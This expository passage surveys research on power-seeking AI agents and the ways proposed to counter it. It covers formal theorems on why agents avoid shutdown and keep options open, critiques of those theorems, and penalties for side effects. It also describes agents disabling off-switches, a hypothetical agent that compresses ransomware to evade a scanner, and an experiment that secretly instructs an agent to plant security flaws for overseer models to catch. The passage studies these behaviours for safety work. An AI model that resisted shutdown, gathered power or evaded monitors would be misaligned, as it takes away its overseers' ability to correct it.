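Here E is the average over reward functions, V(s) is the optimal value of state s under each one, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because, in this model, an agent starting in s receives that reward regardless of what it does.

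The fraction in front rescales the sum. After the subtraction, the first remaining reward has weight γ, the next γ², and so on. Dividing by γ makes the first weight 1, so the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ then turns the sum into a weighted average per step. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an agent can expect from the next step onwards if it acts optimally for whatever reward function it turns out to have.

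Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. From a spot in the right room, it can move to the better of the two spots and stay there, so its reward averages 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

For the near spot in the left room, call its reward x and the far spot's reward y. If x is larger, the agent stays and collects x at every step. If y is larger, it alternates and collects y, x, y, x and so on. In both cases it receives the larger of the two at the first step and x at the second, and the pattern repeats. These rewards average 2/3 and 1/2, and the second of each pair has γ times the weight of the first, so

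POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. The table shows what the two corrections achieve.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5.0 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Near spot, left room | 5.8 | 58.3 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Either spot, right room | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

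Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 gives the agent no more control over anything, but the uncorrected values grow about tenfold, while POWER hardly changes.

For a room with n doors, each leading to an outcome where the agent can stay, POWER is n/(n + 1), the same as the room's value when the agent could look behind the doors before choosing. In that earlier case the agent itself was uncertain. In Turner's model the agent knows its reward function exactly, and the uncertain party is an observer, such as a designer who cannot tell what goal the agent will end up with.

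POWER also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the observer is certain that only the dead end gives reward, the dead end has the highest POWER. The theorems therefore compare states across all redistributions of the rewards. If one state has more options than another in the relabelling sense, it has at least as much POWER under most redistributions, at every γ.

### What the discount factor changes

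How strongly the tendency shows depends on γ, and the doors allow an exact calculation. Let A lead to one permanent outcome and B to a room with n doors, and let every state, including the room itself, pay an independent random amount between 0 and 1. Choosing A gives the agent a reward of a at every step. Choosing B gives it the room's reward w for one step, then the best door's reward m for ever, which is worth (1 − γ)w + γm as a weighted average per step. Because a is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The chance that B is optimal is therefore the expected value of (1 − γ)w + γm:

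(1 − γ)/2 + γn/(n + 1)

| γ | 2 doors | 9 doors | 99 doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only A's reward with the room's, so the doors don't affect its choice. At γ = 0.5, half the weight falls on the room's own reward, and the chance that the agent chooses the room can never exceed 0.75, however many doors there are. A short horizon therefore limits the tendency to keep options open. Turner's post works through the two-door case with candy in place of A and a choice between chocolate and a hug behind B.

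The tendency to keep options open can reverse when the discount factor γ is low. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives an example in which high rewards are more common than low ones and, at γ = 0.12, about 91% of reward functions favour a dead end over a state that still offers a choice.

POWER also depends on γ, and Turner (2022) works out both limits in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. At γ = 0, the POWER of a state is the expected reward of its best immediate successor. If the actions being compared are deterministic and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the action that seeks the most POWER leads to the state with the most immediate successors. A hallway with four exits to dead ends then has a POWER of 4/5, while one with two exits has only 2/3, even if a hundred more rooms lie beyond them.

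At γ = 1, by contrast, only the outcomes where the agent can eventually settle count. Delay does not reduce an outcome's value, and the agent could already reach anything that it can reach after an action. An action can therefore be expected only to maintain the agent's POWER or lower it. If the agent can stay where it is, staying is at least as POWER-seeking as any other action, so an agent that maximised POWER instead of reward could stand outside the doors for ever.

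The argument therefore depends on irreversibility, as option value did. If the agent can get from any state to any other, POWER at γ = 1 is the same everywhere. Below γ = 1, two states that lead to each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A very far-sighted agent therefore has almost nothing to protect in the "ergodic" tasks of much reinforcement learning theory.

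The result at γ = 1 also affects how resource gathering should be described. If an agent could always have picked up a resource, picking it up adds nothing to its POWER at γ = 1 and only prevents a later loss, for example to a rival. Turner and colleagues call an action POWER-seeking if it leads to at least as much POWER as some alternative, even if that alternative discards options.

### Avoiding shutdown

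The theorems that hold at every γ require one set of futures to contain an exact copy of another, and few environments have such symmetries. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise average reward over an infinite time horizon. For these agents, only the states they keep visiting forever have to match. For most reward functions, they end up in the larger of two similar sets of such states.

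Designers often model shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent can settle in any one of N states, including shutdown, and the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Shutdown then has a 1/N chance of being the best state. With a hundred states, staying on is better under 99% of reward functions.

In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, including many unrelated to the game's score. Turner's post applies the same reasoning to noughts and crosses. In one position, five of the six available moves end the game, and the sixth leaves five final boards possible. If the final boards have random rewards and the agent is far-sighted, the sixth move is best for half of the reward functions,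 and each of the others is best for a tenth.

The result concerns where an agent ends up, not the states it passes through on the way. For most reward functions, a robot will not stay idle in the centre of a given room forever, but it may well pass through it. Shutdown is different because an agent that enters it cannot leave.

For the same reason, optimal agents do not always take the action with the higher POWER. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one path gives access to every final outcome that a second path does, and to at least one more. With uniform random rewards, the first path leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the second to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, it is a longer route to an outcome the second path also reaches. The argument is strongest when each action rules out the outcomes of the other.

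Turner and colleagues conclude that far-sighted agents of this kind would generally stop people from switching them off if they physically could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment. Their theorems count only the agent's own options, and they acknowledge that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. The theorems therefore show that agents tend to keep options, but not that they keep too many. The possibility that agents keep too many is still one reason some researchers want to penalise them for gaining or losing options.

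### Agents that are not optimal

The theorems are limited because real agents rarely find the optimal policy and usually observe only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can enter one of two states. The left state leads to two final outcomes, and half of its actions lead to each. The right state leads to three outcomes. Two of them can each be reached by only one action, and an astronomically large number of other actions lead to the third. With uniform rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions, so it can achieve only 1/2 on the right. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows, which is higher for the learning agent on the left.

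Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which is also a chapter of Turner's thesis. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward, can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

The table of six orders shows why this can be enough. Suppose an agent picks each final outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so that it often makes mistakes. It ends up at A with probability 0.67 when A's reward is 2, 0.24 when it is 1 and 0.09 when it is 0. B is still the more likely choice in four of the six orders. The count is the same for an agent that seeks the worst outcome, because the worst outcome is also behind a door in four orders. An agent that takes A out of habit, whatever the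 rewards, is not retargetable, so the argument does not apply to it.

Turner adds that useful training processes are often retargetable, and that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake. In the door example, n doors give B a majority of n to one. However, training must be able to bring the agent to these outcomes. If an agent gave up on the room early in training and never returned, changing the rewards behind the doors would not change its behaviour.

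Training also rules out many possible goals, so a trained agent's goal is not a random draw from all of them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent had learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down. Training determines how the agent values outcomes it has experienced but leaves open how it values others, and most of the goals that remain possible are better served by staying on.

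This is a better model of a trained agent than an agent that has perfectly optimised a random reward function, but it still assumes that the trained agent has a goal in the relevant sense. It also relies on counting the goals that remain. If training favours some of them heavily over others, the count is weak evidence of which one the agent will learn.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe conflates three increasingly strong claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue power. The third, which the argument for an existential threat needs, is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

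He gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals, and showing that power serves one of them does not show that the agent would sacrifice the others to gain power.

Part of this objection already has an answer in reinforcement learning. The reward function is supposed to contain everything the agent values, including human welfare if the agent values it, and the theorems apply to the reward as a whole. But this answer also supports much of Thorstad's objection, because the theorems count reward functions that heavily penalise harming people. An agent with such a reward function will keep its options open only when doing so harms nobody. The theorems do not show how likely training is to produce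 one.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. Such a proof would explain why people could not stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. He adds that having more POWER in Turner's sense only means that an agent is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that very intelligent agents may favour keeping options open. But Gallow points out that disempowering humans could close options off by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

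Avoiding shutdown can be a problem even when an agent has no intention of harming humanity. Designers expect to make mistakes when they specify rewards, and they correct those mistakes by switching the agent off. An agent that has a slightly wrong goal and resists correction will keep pursuing that goal. This reply supports a worry about agents that people cannot correct, but it is far from showing that they would cause a catastrophe.

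Thorstad doubts that training will produce goals wrong enough for that. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Turner had already answered this kind of argument in his thesis, where he argued that a system may know what people want and still not act on it if its objective is something else. One conversation is also weak evidence of how a system would act under pressure to earn reward, which has to be studied with behavioural tests.

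### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad's deeper objection is to the counting. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Its states are all harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other rooms, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

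If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. But a sensible agent might stay out because it would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which would also undermine the original argument, because it relied on shutdown being one state among many.

A defender could reply that only differences that matter to the agent's goal should count. An agent that is indifferent between counting ten sheep and counting eleven has one option there, not two. This seems right, but the same test then applies to the states outside Dreamland, and how many of those count as different depends on what the agent has learned to value. So the structure of the environment is no longer enough to get an answer from the theorem.

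Thorstad's last challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. It will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he does not think he was lucky to avoid having those two values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of bad rearrangements, but hardly makes him more likely to have one.

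Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The counting argument is therefore best read as a claim about what to expect without other information. How much it predicts about a given system depends on how closely training controls what the system comes to value, which the theorems do not establish.

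In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney formalises instrumental convergence using decision theory and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. For example, if one room offers tea or coffee and another offers tea or juice, neither room offers everything the other does, so which one gives the agent more power depends on what it likes to drink. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would include almost everything the alternatives offer, so the ranking would depend much less on the agent's goals.

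Turner's own assessment changed too. In his thesis of May 2022, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. In a note dated 16 May 2023 at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because he thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

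Turner referred readers to another of his essays, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward shapes an agent during training and need not become what the agent pursues. An agent rewarded for opening doors may come to value opening doors, or being in rooms, or nothing that an observer could easily describe as a goal. A theorem about the best policy for each reward function therefore does not directly describe what training produces. Turner did not withdraw the mathematics, and in his note he recommended the work on retargetability as a more realistic treatment of reward.

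## The view that losing or changing options should be penalised

A far-sighted agent protects an option only if keeping it could increase the agent's later reward. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward omits the vase, breaking it does not lower the robot's value estimates. Raising the discount factor γ does not help, because no later reward depends on the vase.

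Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, describe reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers then correct whatever went wrong. A robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because the designers can fix the mistake with the next reward. If it breaks expensive factory equipment, however, the damage carries over into later rounds. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward, even though nobody has specified it yet.

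The proposed remedy adds a term to the reward that depends on what the agent can still achieve. The reasoning is similar to that behind option value, except that here the designers expect to learn something later. An ordinary agent treats its current reward function as final, so its value function doesn't account for the chance that the designers will correct the reward.

### Three ways to score what remains achievable

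Designers could forbid irreversible actions altogether, but some tasks need them: nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty instead, which a large enough task reward can outweigh:

total reward = r(s, a) − βd

Here d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A simple choice for d is the difficulty of returning to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as return is impossible, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. After one unavoidable loss, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid others.

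Relative reachability looks at every state instead. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability in the current state s compared with the baseline state s′:

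d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all N states y. States that have become easier to reach contribute nothing, so only losses count.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function and its own action values Qᵢ. It compares each action a with doing nothing, written ∅:

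penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent receives R(s, a) − λ × penalty/scale. The scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The auxiliary goals can be random and need not include the correct one. The method relies on different goals requiring some of the same things. For instance, a broken conveyor belt hinders almost anything one might want to do in a factory.

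AUP penalises gains as well as losses because of the absolute value. If people will switch the agent off when it does nothing, hiding from them would raise the value of nearly every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. AUP is therefore also relevant to the worry that agents will gather POWER.

The third method rewards the agent for being able to do tasks set later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine that a new task begins wherever the current one leaves off, and that it consists of reaching some goal state. The agent receives an extra reward of

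βD(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of its goal from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, on the reading that γ is the chance that the current task continues for another step.

In this basic form, the agent also gains by preserving things that would have disappeared without it. A refined version gives credit for a future task only if a reference agent that had followed a default course, such as doing nothing, could also complete it. When each action has only one possible outcome, this replaces Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), which gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

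### The weight at which an agent changes course

Suppose an environment has ten states, all of which stay reachable if the agent does nothing. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal. A shortcut makes four states permanently unreachable. A detour keeps all ten reachable, but the extra time reduces the reward by 0.2. For simplicity, a state counts as 1 if the agent can still reach it and 0 otherwise, and the penalty counts each loss once.

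Relative reachability gives the shortcut a value of 1 − 0.4β and the detour a value of 0.8, so the agent switches to the detour once β exceeds 0.5. The future-task method gives the same threshold because it adds 0.6β after the shortcut and β after the detour.

Under AUP with one auxiliary goal per state, the agent also switches to the detour at λ = 0.5 if we average over the goals and leave out the scaling. The threshold rises if one of the six states unaffected by the shortcut starts behind a locked door and the detour unlocks it. AUP penalises the detour by 0.1λ for this gain, so the agent switches only when λ exceeds two thirds. Relative reachability does not penalise the gain, so its threshold stays at 0.5.

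The weight β also has an upper limit of 2.5. If the shortcut is the only way to the goal, the agent takes it only if 1 − 0.4β is positive. Any weight between 0.5 and 2.5 therefore makes the agent avoid a needless loss and accept a necessary one.

These figures hold only if the agent is penalised once for each loss. A penalty that compares the current state with the starting state at every step counts the same lost states each time. If the agent continues for five steps after the loss, the total penalty without discounting is 2β instead of 0.4β, and the acceptable range shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.5.

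### What to compare the agent's action with

The choice of baseline has a further effect, because each one creates its own bad incentive or blind spot.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The environment as the agent first found it | The agent stops changes that others cause |
| Inaction from the start | The environment as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
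| Inaction from the last step (stepwise) | The environment as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the starting state's options open benefits from taking the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. They call this interference.

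A long horizon makes interference hard to avoid. In a two-state example, the environment moves permanently from state 0 to state 1 by default, but the agent can hold it in state 0. Under the basic future-task reward, the agent earns more by holding it there whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), where F(s) is the probability that a future task needs state s, because this keeps state 0 available and only delays access to state 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless future tasks that need state 1 are at least a hundred times as likely as those that need state 0. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their refined version removes this incentive when outcomes are certain. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent would have to know what would have happened on each particular occasion. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should let it happen on that occasion and protect the vase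 on the other nine, which is hard to arrange outside a simulator.

Comparing with inaction from the start removes the incentive to interfere with the sushi, but it penalises success when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

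The stepwise baseline penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But if an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, its breaking is the default outcome, so the agent is not penalised. The usual fix is to simulate both acting and not acting some way into the future, with the agent doing nothing further in either case.

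Without this simulation, the error can be large, as an example involving shutdown shows. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so the comparison registers a loss of only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a loss of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

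Simulation does not always give the agent a reason to prevent damage. In another example from the future-task paper, an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A comparison with inaction from the start would give it a reason to close the door.

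Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to that baseline in 2020, although it can also make an agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. They suggest handling this in the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact. They reason that designers can be expected to specify the task, even if they cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. Others have kept the stepwise version. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses it to penalise only negative effects.

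Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so a stepwise penalty would not apply if it spilled coffee in the car.

### Gridworld experiments, 2018 to 2020

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple Q-learning agents with each combination of baseline and measure. They scored each agent from 0 to 1 on whether it did the task as its designers wanted, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

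In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and AUP both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. With the starting-state baseline, both did worse than an agent with no penalty, which scored 0.8. In a room where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the simple measure of how hard it is to return scored 0 with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction made the starting state unreachable. Relative reachability and AUP scored near 1, because pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it sideways.

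For each combination, the experimenters chose the penalty weight that gave the best score, so the results show what each penalty can achieve at its best weight. A designer who had forgotten the vase could not choose the weight this way.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, switching off one feature at a time. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its off-switch. It should also rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back, and leave alone a pallet moving towards a person.

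| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
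| AUP, no simulation of later steps | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed in two rooms, and AUP failed in the same rooms when it used relative reachability's baseline or its rule of penalising only losses. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five rooms if it used their design choices. The agents normally had 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough, which supports the idea that different goals have requirements in common. Most of the agents, including full AUP, planned with a perfect model of their room.

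In one puzzle from the future-task experiments, the agent collects coins that vanish when taken, with boxes in the way. Krakovna and colleagues compared their method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. Taking the first coin makes return impossible, so that reward then gave the agent no reason to avoid other irreversible changes, and it pushed every box into a position from which the box could not be recovered. The future-task agent went round the boxes in the two-box version. In the three-box version, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode.

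### SafeLife

*SafeLife* is a larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that penalties of this kind needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. This number served as the auxiliary reward, so nobody had specified that the fragile green cells mattered.

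| Task | Damage to green cells, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | higher |
| Building, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder method, which penalised any difference from the starting state, did less damage than AUP in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned nothing in the third task, where the surroundings change by themselves. AUP coped with all four tasks, but better with some than others. The experimenters tested the agents on their training levels, and damage tended to rise with the number of different levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not bring the improvement they had expected from the gridworld results.

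### Adjusting the weight during use

In all these experiments someone had to choose the penalty weight beforehand. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let it change as the agent works. Their system proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. A group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, also scores each action. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe fallback, and the system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

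new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate and η is a step size.

The earlier shortcut example shows how this behaves. Suppose the detour is the fallback and Δ = 0.4 for the shortcut, so the threshold is again 0.5, and the same choice comes up repeatedly in fresh surroundings. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, each shortcut raises λ by 0.095 and each detour lowers it by 0.005. The system takes six shortcuts before λ passes 0.5, then takes detours until λ falls below 0.5 again. After that it repeats a cycle of one shortcut and 19 detours, which gives exactly the 5% rate of harm that the designer asked for.

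Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n choices is at most α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n, where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to force the fallback in every situation. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. But the method suits frequent, minor harms better, because the system keeps returning to the irreversible action at the permitted rate. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. It also needs a fallback that never causes harm and a way to observe the harm after each action.

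They tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time the experimenters secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers each saw the patch and four random files from the project. Always using the most thorough patch solved 29% of the problems and let a flaw through in 55% of cases. Always using the most minimal patch solved 12% and let no flaws through. With α at 0.05, the system solved 14.3% of the problems and let a flaw through in 5.0% of cases. With α at 0.25, it solved 19.7% and let a flaw through in 21.0% of cases.

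The flaw rates follow the targets closely, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Choosing at random between the thorough patch (38% of the time) and the minimal one would also let flaws through in 21% of cases, and would solve about 18.5% of the problems. Using the overseers solves only about four more problems in 300. The trade-off was better in a text-based adventure game, where setting α to 0.15 reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing reward. But the fallback in that game was by definition the action with the fewest violations.

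The overseers' scores can measure anything, such as whether code looks suspicious, and don't have to reflect what the agent can still achieve. The experiments therefore test how well a penalty is calibrated and provide little evidence about whether the agent preserved later options.

### Classing actions by whether they can be undone

Lost options are simpler to track for agents that use software tools. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort tool actions into four classes by how hard they are to reverse if the user changes the request.

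| Class | Example | Cost of a change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (no change to the outside world) | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The cost of the exact reverse action, usually small |
| Compensable | Sending an email, which a correction can follow | Unavoidable |
| Irreversible | Deleting unique data without a backup | The agent can no longer fully meet the new request |

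They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools in the first two classes, and argue that a low ratio makes a task harder to revise with any algorithm. But the ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. A task with one irreversible tool among ten has the same ratio whether the agent calls that tool constantly or never.

When a request changes, their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, reverses or compensates for what it can from that point on, and makes a new plan. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, on tasks such as planning an event, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for starting again from scratch and 2.78 for carrying on under the new request without undoing anything. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for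 restarting. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, its quality advantage over carrying on shrank to 0.03. The tools were simulated, and their classes were already labelled.

The algorithm acts after the agent has lost an option, but a penalty could use the same classes beforehand. *Learning to Undo* (2025) does something similar by subtracting λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is the agent's learned estimate of how reversible the action is. Neither approach measures the size of a loss, so neither distinguishes deleting one unique file from deleting a thousand, since both are irreversible. Relative reachability was meant to solve this problem.

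### Whether penalties block useful change

Critics object that an agent with such a penalty will avoid useful changes along with harmful ones. This is true at high weights. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and sets every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so finishing the task is worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if the weight λ exceeds 1. In *SafeLife*, agents with a high enough weight stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties for violations that a program can check, found that training on a penalty without any reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

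The objection is weaker when the penalty has a moderate weight. *SafeLife 1.0* had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal agents but need not be true of learned ones. In two of their four tasks, the agent with the penalty earned more than the agent without it, and they suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. In the task with more green cells, however, the agent with the penalty earned less reward and took about 780 steps per episode instead of 472.

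In a harder version of the problem, no choice of the weight β works. Suppose making an omelette earns a reward of 1 and unavoidably makes four of ten states unreachable. A vase stands on the way to the stove. Breaking it makes one more state unreachable, and walking round it reduces the reward by 0.3. Sparing the vase is worthwhile only if 0.1β exceeds 0.3, so β has to be above 3. But at that weight the penalty for making the omelette, 0.4β, is greater than the reward. The agent makes the omelette and breaks the vase if β is below 2, and does nothing if β is above 2.

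The difficulty arises because the penalty treats the loss of an egg and the loss of a vase as comparable whenever they make similar numbers of states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but the designer would again have to make sure that the feedback covered the vase, which is part of the work the penalty was supposed to avoid.

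Penalising only losses would leave the agent free to make improvements, while penalising every difference can do more to obstruct desirable change, as Krakovna and colleagues note. But in their off-switch test, with inaction from the start as the baseline, the relative reachability and AUP agents disabled the switch when penalised only for losses and left it alone when penalised for gains as well. Repairing a machine and escaping correction can both increase what the agent can achieve, and the penalty does not distinguish between them.

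## The view that agents should be trained to ignore later steps

Some researchers would train an agent to ignore later rewards rather than penalise it for changing its options. Disabling an off-switch, gathering resources and tampering with a sensor usually take effort now and bring reward only later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits that later reward to the action that prepared for it, which makes the action more likely. If training reinforces each action only by its immediate reward, a reward ten steps later does not make the earlier action more likely, and the agent has no trained incentive to prepare for it.

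Short-sighted training doesn't require designers to recognise unwanted strategies or list them in advance. Designers usually respond to bad behaviour by changing the reward to discourage it, which works only if they notice the behaviour. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that is learning to make money with a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. A simple malware scanner would catch the ransomware. But if the designers then train the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because compression leads to a profitable attack later. Under short-sighted training, the later profit would not reinforce the compression.

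### Time-limited myopia

The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent time-limited myopic if it gives no weight to anything after the present step, which corresponds to γ = 0. For example, such an agent imitating a human would never imitate badly now to make the human easier to imitate later.

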